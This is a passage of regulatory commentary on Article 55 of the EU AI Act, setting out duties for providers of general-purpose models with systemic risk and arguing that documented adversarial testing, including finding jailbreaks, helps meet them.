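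Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, explicitly including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit the code of practice for these rules and a similar Californian law.

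Testing meets the first of these demands directly, because the article requires providers to look for failures but doesn't require that they find none. A company that finds and documents a jailbreak has done part of what the law requires. A company would struggle to call its methods state of the art if it only ran a fixed list of old prompts and found nothing, because many defences have passed such tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. Testing can also show whether a particular fix works. A safety case has to address whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while incident reports and protection against theft depend on how the company runs its operations.
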